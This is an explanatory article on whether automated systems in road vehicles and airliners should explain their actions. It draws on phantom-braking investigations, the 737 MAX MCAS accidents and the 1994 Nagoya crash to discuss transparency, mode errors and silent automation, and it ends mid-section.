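# Should Autonomous Systems Explain Their Actions? Transparency in Aircraft and Road Vehicles

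## What it means for a machine to explain its actions

Cars and airliners carry software that operates the brakes, steering or tail surfaces without a command from the driver or pilot. Researchers in human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people and machines work together, have long asked how much people should learn about what such software does, and when. The question applies to dashboard chimes, flight manuals and the data that investigators recover after a crash.

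A mild case is phantom braking, in which a car on cruise control brakes on an open, sunny motorway with no vehicle in its lane to set it off. The car slows by 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed a four-year investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records this pattern in complaints about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y from 2021 and 2022, a group of some 695,000 cars. Many drivers mentioned shadows on the road. Typically they pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking and drove on. NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that it had not found the cars to be free of a safety defect.

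During the seconds when a car is braking on its own, the driver mainly needs to know whether it is reacting to a real obstacle. The driver should let it brake if there is a stopped car ahead that they missed, but if the road is clear, they should accelerate before the vehicle behind gets too close. The braking feels the same in both situations. If the software mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the driver can find out why later.

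Software that falsely detects an obstacle has no separate signal to distinguish it from a real one. A message such as "braking for vehicle ahead" would then describe the software's state accurately but be wrong about the road. A display can usefully show what the software has detected and where, so that the driver can check it against the view through the windscreen.

### The basic terms

Automation is machinery or software that carries out a task a person would otherwise do. An autonomous system is automation, however simple, that chooses and carries out actions without a person ordering each one. Cruise control that can brake for traffic is therefore autonomous in a small way, because the driver sets the speed and following distance but the software chooses when to brake.

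Authority is how far a system may move the controls on its own, and whether a person can stop it. The Tesla drivers could stop theirs by pressing the brake. Authority matters for explanation because a message given while the system is acting can change the outcome only if someone still has a working control.

A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to the same input. Lifting a foot from the accelerator normally slows a car, but the car holds its speed if cruise control is on. Modes easily cause confusion. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* (1995), pointed out that a person supervising flexible automation must know more about the system than before, and must also keep track of which mode is active and what the automation is doing in it.

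Transparency is how well people can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An explanation is a statement of why a system acted or is about to act, and it may come before, during or after the act. A driver can have one without much of the other. A dashboard that shows every vehicle the cameras have detected provides considerable transparency without giving a reason for any action. A letter from the manufacturer three weeks later may fully explain why the car braked on one occasion without helping the driver anticipate the next.

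In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, a talk to human-factors specialists, Mica Endsley (2019) distinguished explainability from transparency by when and where the information appears. In her account, explainability often looks backward, concentrates on why, and is separate from the system's actions. Transparency is real-time, belongs in the operator's interface, and covers much more: what the system knows and does not know about the situation, what it is doing, what it will or can do in the near future, and whether it can handle the conditions ahead or the operator has to step in. It also covers why, by showing the system's current goal and the logic behind its behaviour. A transparent display therefore gives reasons briefly, while they can still affect what the operator does.

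The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee concerned mostly with military operations, arranged the same ideas differently. It used "system transparency" as the general term, covering both "display transparency" (real-time) and "explainability" (backward-looking). The committee reasoned that a person who is busy controlling something cannot absorb a long account of a machine's reasoning. In fast situations, decisions therefore have to rest on the display, and explanations mostly improve the person's mental model, the working picture of how the system behaves, for next time. When there is time to think before deciding, an explanation can affect the decision itself. The committee offered this as its opinion, not as an experimental result, though a driver with two seconds to act seems unlikely to be able to use a paragraph of explanation.

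### The opposite sense of "transparent"

Some engineers use "transparent" to mean invisible. In computer networking and remote operation, a transparent system is one whose users forget it is there and feel that they are working on the task directly. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call this "seeing-through" transparency and contrast it with "seeing-into" transparency, where operators can observe the automation's goals, activities and workings. A specification that asks for "transparent braking" could therefore lead to either a display of detected objects or no indication at all. Skraaning and his co-authors would prefer to call the visible kind "apparency", a term from 1978, but they mostly use "seeing-into transparency" in their paper.

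Invisible automation is sometimes the better design. Skraaning and colleagues credit electronic stability control, which silently compensates for lost grip during braking and steering, with saving thousands of lives a year, and they see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. They put MCAS, the 737 MAX software that moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down, in the same "seeing-through" category of automation that is invisible to its operator, and two crews died fighting it. They leave open which features of a task should determine whether automation is hidden or shown. In the rest of this subject, "transparent" means visible.

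### Four questions from the cockpit

Pilots faced the problem before drivers did. In the 1980s, airlines received aircraft with screens in place of many dials and software that could fly most of a route. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight.

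Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, credit Wiener's cockpit observations from that period with four questions that pilots wanted answered:

- What is it doing now?
- Why is it doing that?
- How did I get here?
- What will it do next?

Pilots of modern aircraft, they add, still ask questions of this type.

The four questions apply easily to a car on the motorway. The car is braking, though the driver may not know which of its systems is responsible. A chime helps the driver identify the system, because Tesla's emergency braking, which NHTSA treats as separate from the cruise-control braking in the complaints, comes with audible and visual collision warnings. The car is braking because its software has detected an obstacle, rightly or wrongly. "How did I get here?" is a question about modes. The driver switched on cruise control some miles back, and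 the complaints concern only braking with such a system engaged. What happens next is perhaps the most pressing question, since the car might release the brakes in a second or continue to a standstill.

All four assume that the machine may do things nobody asked for. The Flight Safety Foundation wants pilots to be able to answer three questions at any time in flight: what did I tell the aircraft to do, is it doing that, and what did I plan for it to do next? These questions work well for an autopilot that follows settings, but they help less with software that acts without being told to, because the answer to "what did I tell it to do?" doesn't explain the action.

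Designers can't answer Wiener's questions simply by publishing the design. Barshi and colleagues distinguish between the machine model, which describes how the system works; the interface model, which contains the information a user should need to operate it; and the user model, which is what an individual actually believes. Each leaves out part of the one before. An interface has to omit some detail to be usable, but if it omits a condition that determines what the system does, the system can look random to its operator even though its designer can fully predict it.

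### When to tell, and whom

People can learn about an automatic action beforehand from manuals and training, as it happens from a display or an alert, and afterwards from a record. An alert is a light, sound, vibration or message that calls for attention.

Telling people beforehand is easy but has an obvious limit, as a dispute over Honda's emergency braking shows. In April 2024 NHTSA stepped up an investigation into CR-V and Accord cars that braked inadvertently. It had 1,294 consumer complaints and, after removing duplicates across all its sources, counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the fault. Honda said some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limitations. It made the same argument in NHTSA's investigation of its Insight and Passport models, where it knew of 412 reports. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking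 or had called it normal operation.

Even if Honda was right about its customers, a driver who has read that the car sometimes brakes for nothing still does not know, when it brakes, whether this is one of those times. Training covers only the general rule, so the driver needs something in the car to identify the particular case as it happens. Barshi and colleagues also note that a user's mental model decays with time and lack of practice, and suffers under fatigue and stress, which is when an emergency system is likely to act.

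Specialists disagree about how much to rely on explanations given while the machine is acting, according to the National Academies. Some think real-time displays matter more when software learns, because what operators learned in training goes out of date. Others think people in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate a machine's performance as it happens, so explanations have to come in training and briefings beforehand or in the debriefing afterwards. The committee left the question to further research on different types of operation and degrees of time pressure. For a braking event of one to three seconds, it seems sensible to show an alert and an outline of the detected object during the event and to explain the reasoning before or after it.

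The right explanation also depends on who receives it. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from traceability. Operators need comprehensibility to rely on automation to the right degree, while regulators and licence holders need traceability to find out how a failure occurred and prevent another. The working group for IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on transparency, divided recipients more finely, into users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the wider public.

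Passengers should be considered separately, because most of them have no controls to use. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unfamiliar turn while its passenger wonders why. They want such systems to explain their decisions on demand. A passenger can wait half a minute for that explanation, unlike a driver during a braking event.

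Mechanics need facts that would be useless to either. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a fault in Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks whose radar software failed to save its settings. The software instead used a default that placed the radar further left than it was, so it could mistake slow or stationary objects in the left lane for obstacles in the truck's path. Paccar, the manufacturer, recalled more than 6,000 trucks and estimated that 0.1% of them had the defect. A technician can find the cause by comparing the stored setting with the radar's actual mounting, but a dashboard message based on the radar's output could not have revealed it, because that output was wrong.

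A regulator needs data from many cars. In the Tesla case, NHTSA twice asked the company for data on production and field incidents, and for its own assessment of the problem. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the company's mid-2021 move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, a pattern no single driver could have noticed. Tesla issued software updates in February and March 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

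For one unexpected stab of braking, then, five people need five accounts:

| Audience | When it is useful | What it has to contain | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Within about a second | That the car is braking, for what object, and where | Leave the brakes alone or press the accelerator |
| Passenger | Within a minute or so | Why the car slowed and whether the trip goes on | Relax, or ask to get out |
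| Maintainer | At the next service | Sensor position, stored settings, software version | Reproduce the fault and repair it |
| Regulator | Over months | Frequency and harm across all cars of the type | Seek a recall or close the case |
| Investigator | After a crash | A timed record of detections, brake commands and driver inputs | Reconstruct the cause |

An aircraft would put the pilot in the driver's row and leave the rest much as it is.

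### A form of the question that evidence can settle

The question "Should autonomous systems explain their actions?" is too vague to test in an experiment. A testable version specifies what information the system must give, to whom, by when, and with what effect on safety. For example, an experiment could test whether a car has fewer collisions if it outlines the detected object on the driver's display within half a second of starting to brake than if it shows no outline.

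Experimenters could test that in a simulator, but they would need to stage both real and phantom obstacles. They would also need to count both the drivers who let false braking continue and those who cancel necessary braking. A display that taught drivers to press the accelerator as soon as the car braked might work very well for phantom obstacles but cause a fatal crash when an obstacle was real.

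People's trust in a system is not an adequate measure of how well it explains its actions. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations improved people's trust in automation, but warn that explanations can lead to over-reliance even when they contain no meaningful new information. A driver may therefore feel better informed without being any safer.

Telling people may also make no difference to safety in a given case. The Tesla drivers recovered by themselves and no collisions were recorded, so a better display might have spared them alarm but would not have prevented any known crash. The Honda complaints do include crashes, so a better display might have had more effect there. But if a car brakes hard with another vehicle close behind, even a driver who immediately understands what has happened may not be able to act in time. Preventing such a crash would then require software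 that brakes by mistake less often.

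## How an unannounced system led to the 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 aboard. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s that had taken off minutes earlier. In both, a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

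A Tesla driver could cancel phantom braking by pressing the accelerator. When a 737's nose drops, pilots naturally pull back on the control column, but that did not stop MCAS, which the Lion Air pilots did not know existed.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX is a version of the older 737 Next Generation with larger engines in redesigned housings. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traces MCAS to those engines. Boeing's tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, bringing it closer to a stall. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and also added MCAS, an extension of the speed trim system that already moved the tail automatically on earlier 737s. MCAS at first covered only a middle range of speeds, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds.

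MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally tilt the stabilizer to "trim" the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. The cockpit scale runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to about 17, and each unit is one degree of tilt.

A pilot who pulls the nose up towards a stall should feel the control column getting heavier, and MCAS made it heavier by trimming nose-down. Barshi and colleagues say this mimicked the feel of the 737 NG, whose approval was the basis for certifying the MAX. *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, adds that Boeing kept the two aircraft as similar as possible to limit certification changes and pilot training. When MCAS worked properly, a pilot would therefore have noticed only that the MAX handled like a familiar aircraft.

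### One activation in numbers

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS could start only with the flaps fully retracted, the autopilot off and the angle of attack above a threshold that varied with speed. The MAX has a vane on each side of the nose to measure that angle, and two flight control computers. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of Lion Air 610, only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, using the vane on its own side, and the computers alternated between flights. One bad vane could therefore trigger MCAS while the other was reading correctly.

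Once triggered, MCAS used an electric motor to move the stabilizer in the nose-down direction at about 0.27 degrees a second. How far the stabilizer moved depended on the angle of attack and the speed. When the angle fell back below the threshold, MCAS was supposed to return the stabilizer to its previous position, but with a vane stuck on a high reading this never happened.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel, which drive the same motor. Using the switches also reset MCAS. If the vane still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. This logic was based on the assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim.

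*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), gives timings for one full MCAS cycle on the Ethiopian flight. MCAS started at 05:40:00 and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds, or 0.28 units a second, close to the rate given above. By then the captain was pulling on the column with a force of about 90 pounds. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which recovered 0.2 units. Five seconds after he released the trim switches, MCAS started again.

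Barshi and colleagues describe the five seconds as a fixed pause after each MCAS movement. The recorded times fit KNKT's version better, since 13 seconds passed between the end of the first movement and the start of the second. So a short correction by the pilot was enough to restart MCAS without undoing much of its previous movement.

With the flaps up, the pilots' switches also moved the stabilizer at a lower rate than MCAS did. In the second cycle, the captain needed nine seconds of trim to undo seven seconds of MCAS. At that ratio, he would have needed nearly twelve seconds to undo the first activation.

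### Why pulling back did not stop it

The 737 has long had a safeguard against a faulty trim motor. A switch under the cockpit floor stops the motor if a pilot moves the column against the direction of trim. On the 737 NG, this safeguard worked whether the autopilot, the speed trim system or a pilot's thumb switch was running the motor.

MCAS had to trim nose-down when a pilot was pulling back, so the floor switch would have stopped it. Boeing therefore disabled the switch in that direction while MCAS was active.

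Barshi and colleagues analyse the result with a state diagram, which shows the conditions a machine can be in and the events that move it between them. The trim motor is either engaged or disengaged. When it is trimming nose-down, pulling the column back disengages it unless MCAS is supplying the command. The designers could predict this, but pilots could not, because no cockpit indication showed which system was running the motor.

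The change also made the controls inconsistent, because pushing the control column forward still always stopped nose-up trim. Barshi and colleagues think this would confuse pilots even if a display showed them what MCAS was doing.

### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left vane with one that read 21 degrees too high. Their installation test did not detect the error.

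On take-off the next morning, the captain's stick shaker, a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, activated as the nose wheel left the runway. It ran for most of the flight. Within 40 seconds the first officer had reported that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The bad vane caused both the stall warning and the disagreements, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude. The captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed but got no response.

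About two minutes into the flight the crew finished retracting the flaps, and MCAS moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. The captain ordered the flaps out again and trimmed back up. Barshi and colleagues note that MCAS would not have reactivated if the flaps had stayed out, and the flight could have landed safely. The crew had no way of knowing that. KNKT also recorded several short automatic nose-down trim movements while the flaps were out, when MCAS could not operate, so the crew could not have identified the cause from the trim wheel's movement alone.

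The crew raised the flaps again less than three minutes later, without any discussion on the voice recorder. Over the next five minutes MCAS repeatedly trimmed nose-down, for up to seven seconds at a time. The captain usually interrupted it with his thumb switch and brought the stabilizer back to between 4.5 and 6.3 units. He never mentioned this to the first officer, who was finding and reading the airspeed checklist and answering repeated heading instructions from air traffic control. Neither pilot used the two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor.

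By Barshi and colleagues' count, MCAS had activated 21 times when the captain asked the first officer to take over. The aircraft was in trim at that moment. Over the next minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for a total of about 24 seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. The stabilizer moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, and his pull on the column rose to 93 pounds. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK. The flight data recording stopped 60 seconds after the first officer said he had control.

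### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on the 737 MAX. The directive added the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading to the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, according to *NTSB Summary* (2019) on the aviation blog Fear of Landing. It told pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Barshi and colleagues say the Ethiopian crew "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had refreshed their training on how to disable it.

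The left vane on flight 302 read normally during the take-off roll but failed just after lift-off. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right vane showed about 15. The stick shaker started, and the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. After the second attempt he asked, "What's going on?" The third attempt worked, but the autopilot disconnected itself after about half a minute. Four seconds later the flaps finished retracting and MCAS began to trim.

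| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims up, 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS activation, about 7 seconds | About 0.4 (calculated) |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims up, 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew probably moves switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, motor disconnected | 2.3 |
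| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS activation, about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain told him to go ahead. They found the right switches within 40 seconds of the first MCAS activation, and the third MCAS command had no effect.

But the switches also disconnected the pilots' thumb switches, which left the stabilizer stuck at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS started. The only other way to move the stabilizer was by hand, using a wheel beside the pilots' seats that was linked to the tail by cables, but the crew could not turn the wheel. Barshi and colleagues explain that when the stabilizer is far enough out of position, the aerodynamic forces on it can be too strong for pilots to overcome with either the wheel or the column.

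The aircraft was also accelerating. It passed its 340-knot limit 43 seconds after the cutout, and an overspeed warning came on while the stick shaker was still active. By then, the false vane reading had left the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, without valid commands. The crew received no alert about this, and the only sign was a mode display that still showed "ARM" when it would normally have changed to "N1".

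Both pilots pulled on the column with forces of 80 to 110 pounds. The nose rose when they pulled together and dropped when only one did. After about two and a half minutes, someone made two brief nose-up inputs with the electric trim. These moved the stabilizer, so the cutout switches were probably no longer in CUTOUT. MCAS started again five seconds later. The nose dropped by more than eight degrees in 3.5 seconds, and the recorders stopped within half a minute.

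### What Boeing left out

According to KNKT, Boeing's flight manual and crew training for the MAX did not mention MCAS. A pilot moving from the 737 NG would therefore have expected the control column to stop runaway trim, as it always had. Congress passed a law on disclosing such systems in 2020.

A second omission began as a software error. An alert reading "AOA DISAGREE" was supposed to appear when the two vanes' readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Boeing had fitted it to every new NG since 2006 and specified it as standard on the MAX, but the MAX's display software activated it only if the airline had also bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Boeing told investigators that about 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, so the alert did not work for the other 80%. The share of aircraft without a working alert may have been different, because airlines' fleets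 vary in size.

Boeing discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety, reasoning that the alert only supplemented the airspeed and altitude warnings and that its checklist required no action from the crew. Boeing planned to correct the error in a 2020 software update. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing safety board also concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, but the company moved the correction to an earlier date.

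Lion Air had not bought the option, and mechanics arguably needed the AOA DISAGREE alert more than pilots did. The evening before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty vane, and MCAS activated repeatedly. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for column feel. The crew did not report the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches, and they could not report AOA DISAGREE because the alert had not appeared. KNKT concluded that only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have fixed the fault.

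The FAA also lacked information about what pilots would face if a false vane reading triggered MCAS. Manufacturers write safety assessments, which the FAA reviews and accepts. Boeing's assessment for the stabilizer trim covered MCAS running when it should not, but the version the NTSB reviewed left out the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a bad vane would set off at the same time.

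### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing's engineers had tested unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. They moved the stabilizer nose-down at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have, so the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the failed vane that might cause such an activation, so the pilots did not also have to deal with a shaking column and conflicting instruments.

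Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and be able to counter it with normal movements of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would retrim immediately to relieve the forces on the column and carry out the memorised procedure. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, its pilots tried the new version in the simulator and the company kept the classification.

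The NTSB found in 2019 that the crews on the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Faced with a mixture of alerts, neither accident crew started the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first nose-down movement. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and the experience of crews facing several alarms at once. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

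The National Transportation Safety Board made seven recommendations to the FAA. One would require Boeing to reconsider every MAX safety assessment that relied on immediate and correct pilot action, taking into account all the alerts that might occur together, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. Another would apply the same requirement to other manufacturers of US-certified airliners. The board also wanted the FAA to find better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and to develop diagnostic tools that would direct a crew's attention to the most important failure. It cited FAA research that had found secondary warnings could make the primary fault hard to identify, a conclusion the FAA reached in 1996, according to Fear of Landing.

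The redesign mainly reduced the system's authority. Boeing announced in 2019 that MCAS would operate only if both vanes agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never trim further than pilots could overcome with the column. The FAA (2021) listed the single vane and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Boeing also revised the manuals and pilot training. On the two accident flights the vanes differed by about 20 and 59 degrees, so under the new logic MCAS would not have activated and forced the nose down. The pilots would still have had a shaking column and conflicting airspeeds.

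### Would an explanation have prevented the crashes?

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe, 2022) calls the case "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". The case has become a standard example of "strong, silent" automation. Clancey (2019), who had worked on explanations in the 1970s medical program MYCIN, told a human-factors conference that adding an explanation module to the MAX would not have prevented the crashes. He blamed inadequate methods of design, certification and training. In his view, explanation has to be designed into the whole system of people and machines, so missing manual pages would be part of the same failure.

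Lion Air 610 strongly supports the first claim. For five minutes the captain kept the aircraft close to its normal trim. If either pilot had moved the cutout switches during that time, the aircraft would very probably have stayed flyable. To do that, they needed to know that the trim was running away and that pulling back would not stop it. They spent those minutes on a checklist for unreliable airspeed instead.

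Ethiopian 302 gives Clancey more support. Its crew knew about the switches and used them quickly but still crashed. It might have helped them to know how far out of trim the aircraft was and how long to hold the thumb switch before cutting off the motor. At the rate the captain had achieved, about eleven more seconds of electric trim would have returned the stabilizer to 4.6 units. He would then have had five seconds to use the cutout switches before MCAS restarted. It is doubtful that he could have taken in such an instruction while low over the ground with the column shaking.

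An explanation module could have made matters worse. If it had relied on the same input as MCAS, it would have reported something like "trimming nose-down: angle of attack too high". This would have matched the stick shaker's stall warning, and a pilot who believed both might have left the nose down. A car that reports an obstacle where there is only a shadow has the same problem.

To give the real reason for moving the stabilizer, the software would have had to compare the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes and report that they disagreed. Software that can make that comparison can also be programmed not to move the stabilizer when the readings conflict, and Boeing's redesigned software works this way.

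Barshi and colleagues still see value in telling pilots more. They suggest making the column's behaviour predictable through a prominent indication of the active mode, an alert or better training. Any of these might have been enough on Lion Air 610.

The best chance to prevent that crash came the evening before, when nobody would have had to react in seconds. If the AOA DISAGREE alert had been working, the captain who landed in Jakarta could have reported it, and mechanics could have checked the vane overnight. He might still not have reported it, since his crew left out other important symptoms. An overnight check could not have helped the Ethiopian flight, whose vane failed after take-off.

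### Could better-trained crews have recovered?

Some commentators blame the pilots more than the aircraft. Fear of Landing describes a *New York Times* article in which William Langewiesche absolved Boeing and attributed the crashes to a loss of basic flying skill among pilots used to automation.

The best evidence for this view comes from the crew that flew to Jakarta the evening before the Lion Air crash. Nobody had told them about MCAS either. After several activations they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain moved the switches to CUTOUT. He put them back, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the motor off again. They trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

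KNKT's report also gives some support to concerns about training. Examiners had noted in 2016 that the accident flight's first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft manually, and in 2018 that he needed to improve his situational awareness. Euronews (2019) summarised the Indonesian findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

Investigators disagreed more openly about the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian report listed the probable cause as repeated MCAS inputs triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after Ethiopian investigators left them out of the final report. The comments concerned insufficient attention to human performance, according to the NTSB (2023). Flightradar24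 reports that France's investigation bureau also published separate comments.

The critics have a point about the airspeed. The stabilizer became harder to move by hand as the aircraft flew faster, and the aircraft spent more than two minutes above its speed limit while a warning sounded. Disconnecting the autothrottle, which is part of the runaway stabilizer procedure, and reducing power might have kept the trim wheel usable.

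Barshi and colleagues suggest that the failure was harder to handle than it looks in hindsight, because a stall warning just above the runway causes fear, which reduces the working memory pilots need to reason through an unfamiliar fault. Even the crew that reached Jakarta found the remedy by trial and error, without learning the cause. Pilots recovered on one of the three flights, so the failure was survivable, but Boeing had certified the aircraft on the assumption that they would handle it routinely.

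## The argument against powerful automation that stays silent

Boeing counted on pilots to step in if MCAS went wrong. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two safety researchers, think designers too readily rely on people to intervene when those people can barely follow what the machine is doing. Their paper *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes this as a general danger, present in drug infusion pumps and automated share trading as well as aircraft.

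The argument starts from the literal-minded machine, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener (not the Wiener of the four cockpit questions) warned about in 1950. Such a machine does what would be right in the situation its inputs describe, but it cannot check whether that situation is real. MCAS responded correctly for an aircraft close to a stall, but neither 737 MAX was close to a stall when MCAS first activated.

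### The premises

Woods and Nadine Sarter were already writing about "strong, silent, difficult to direct" automation in 2000. Set out as premises, the argument that they and Dekker have developed runs as follows:

1. Every automated system acts on a model of the world, made up of its inputs and its designers' assumptions.
2. The model will sometimes be wrong.
3. The system cannot tell that its model is wrong, so it carries on.
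4. A person then has to notice that its behaviour is inappropriate and redirect it.
5. Poor feedback and clumsy controls prevent people from doing this in time.

A system with a lot of authority, poor feedback and clumsy controls will therefore sometimes do serious harm before anyone can stop it.

"Strong" refers to the system's authority. Dekker and Woods point out that this authority often comes from the designers rather than the pilots on board, as when a system can take control because its inputs indicate that the aircraft is outside safe limits.

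"Silent" automation has low observability, meaning that pilots cannot easily answer Earl Wiener's four cockpit questions, even if the system makes sounds or displays information. Upcoming changes matter most, because a supervisor who sees one coming still has time to act.

Automation is "difficult to direct" when people cannot easily adjust it as conditions change. A pilot wants to know how to make it do something else or stop. Dekker and Woods think pilots need ways to redirect a system before they have to switch it off and fly by hand.

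The third premise is too sweeping if it means that software can never detect a bad input. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, for example, compares readings from two vanes, although it would miss an error if both vanes failed in the same way. The fourth premise assumes that the system cannot shut itself down safely. That is often true of an aircraft close to the ground, but a drug pump might be able to stop and sound an alarm. The fifth is a claim about how people behave, and much of the evidence for it comes from accident investigations.

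### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. People can also make a mode error by doing nothing, if they leave a task to automation that has stopped doing it. Some mode changes are indirect, meaning the automation changes its own settings beyond what the pilot specifically asked for.

The result is often an automation surprise, in which a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. Surprises can begin with a pilot's slip, as in a 1994 crash at Nagoya, or with a faulty altimeter, as in a 2009 crash near Amsterdam. In both crashes, the crew misunderstood what the automation was doing.

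### Nagoya, 1994

China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed while approaching Nagoya on 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, Japan, 1996) describes a conflict between the crew's inputs and the autopilot's.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around, the climb a crew makes after abandoning a landing. The lever is just below the thrust lever's knob, and it moves in the same direction as the thrust lever does when pilots reduce thrust. The engines sped up, the aircraft levelled off above its descent path, and the display changed to GO AROUND. The captain noticed within about five seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it".

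Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The commission could not establish which one, but thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the descent path. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots engaged in that mode and began trimming the nose up while the first officer was pushing the control wheel forward to descend.

The first officer's control wheel moved the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The autopilot kept control of the stabilizer, so the two could work in opposite directions. In about 18 seconds the autopilot moved the stabilizer from −5.3 degrees to −12.3, close to its nose-up limit. At first his push on the wheel cancelled the effect, and the aircraft even started to descend. But the whole stabilizer has about three times the area of the elevators, so moving it one degree had considerably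 more effect than moving them one degree.

The first officer apparently used the trim switch three times. In manual flight this would have moved the stabilizer back, but it had no effect with an autopilot engaged. The captain warned him twice more about the go-around mode. The crew probably tried to select landing mode directly, which could not cancel a go-around. To cancel it, they had to choose both a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode.

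The first officer disconnected the autopilots 44 seconds after the slip, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. A few seconds later the angle of attack passed 11.5 degrees and automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and held the wheel fully forward. When the aircraft kept climbing, he decided to go around after all and added more thrust. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever.

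Pushing the wheel forward is the normal way to descend in manual flight, but with the autopilots in go-around mode it was a mode error. The commission thought the captain either did not realise that the autopilots were on or believed that a pilot could override them, perhaps because of his experience on Boeing 747s. The A300 did let pilots assist the autopilot by pushing on the wheel in some other phases of an approach, which may have added to the confusion.

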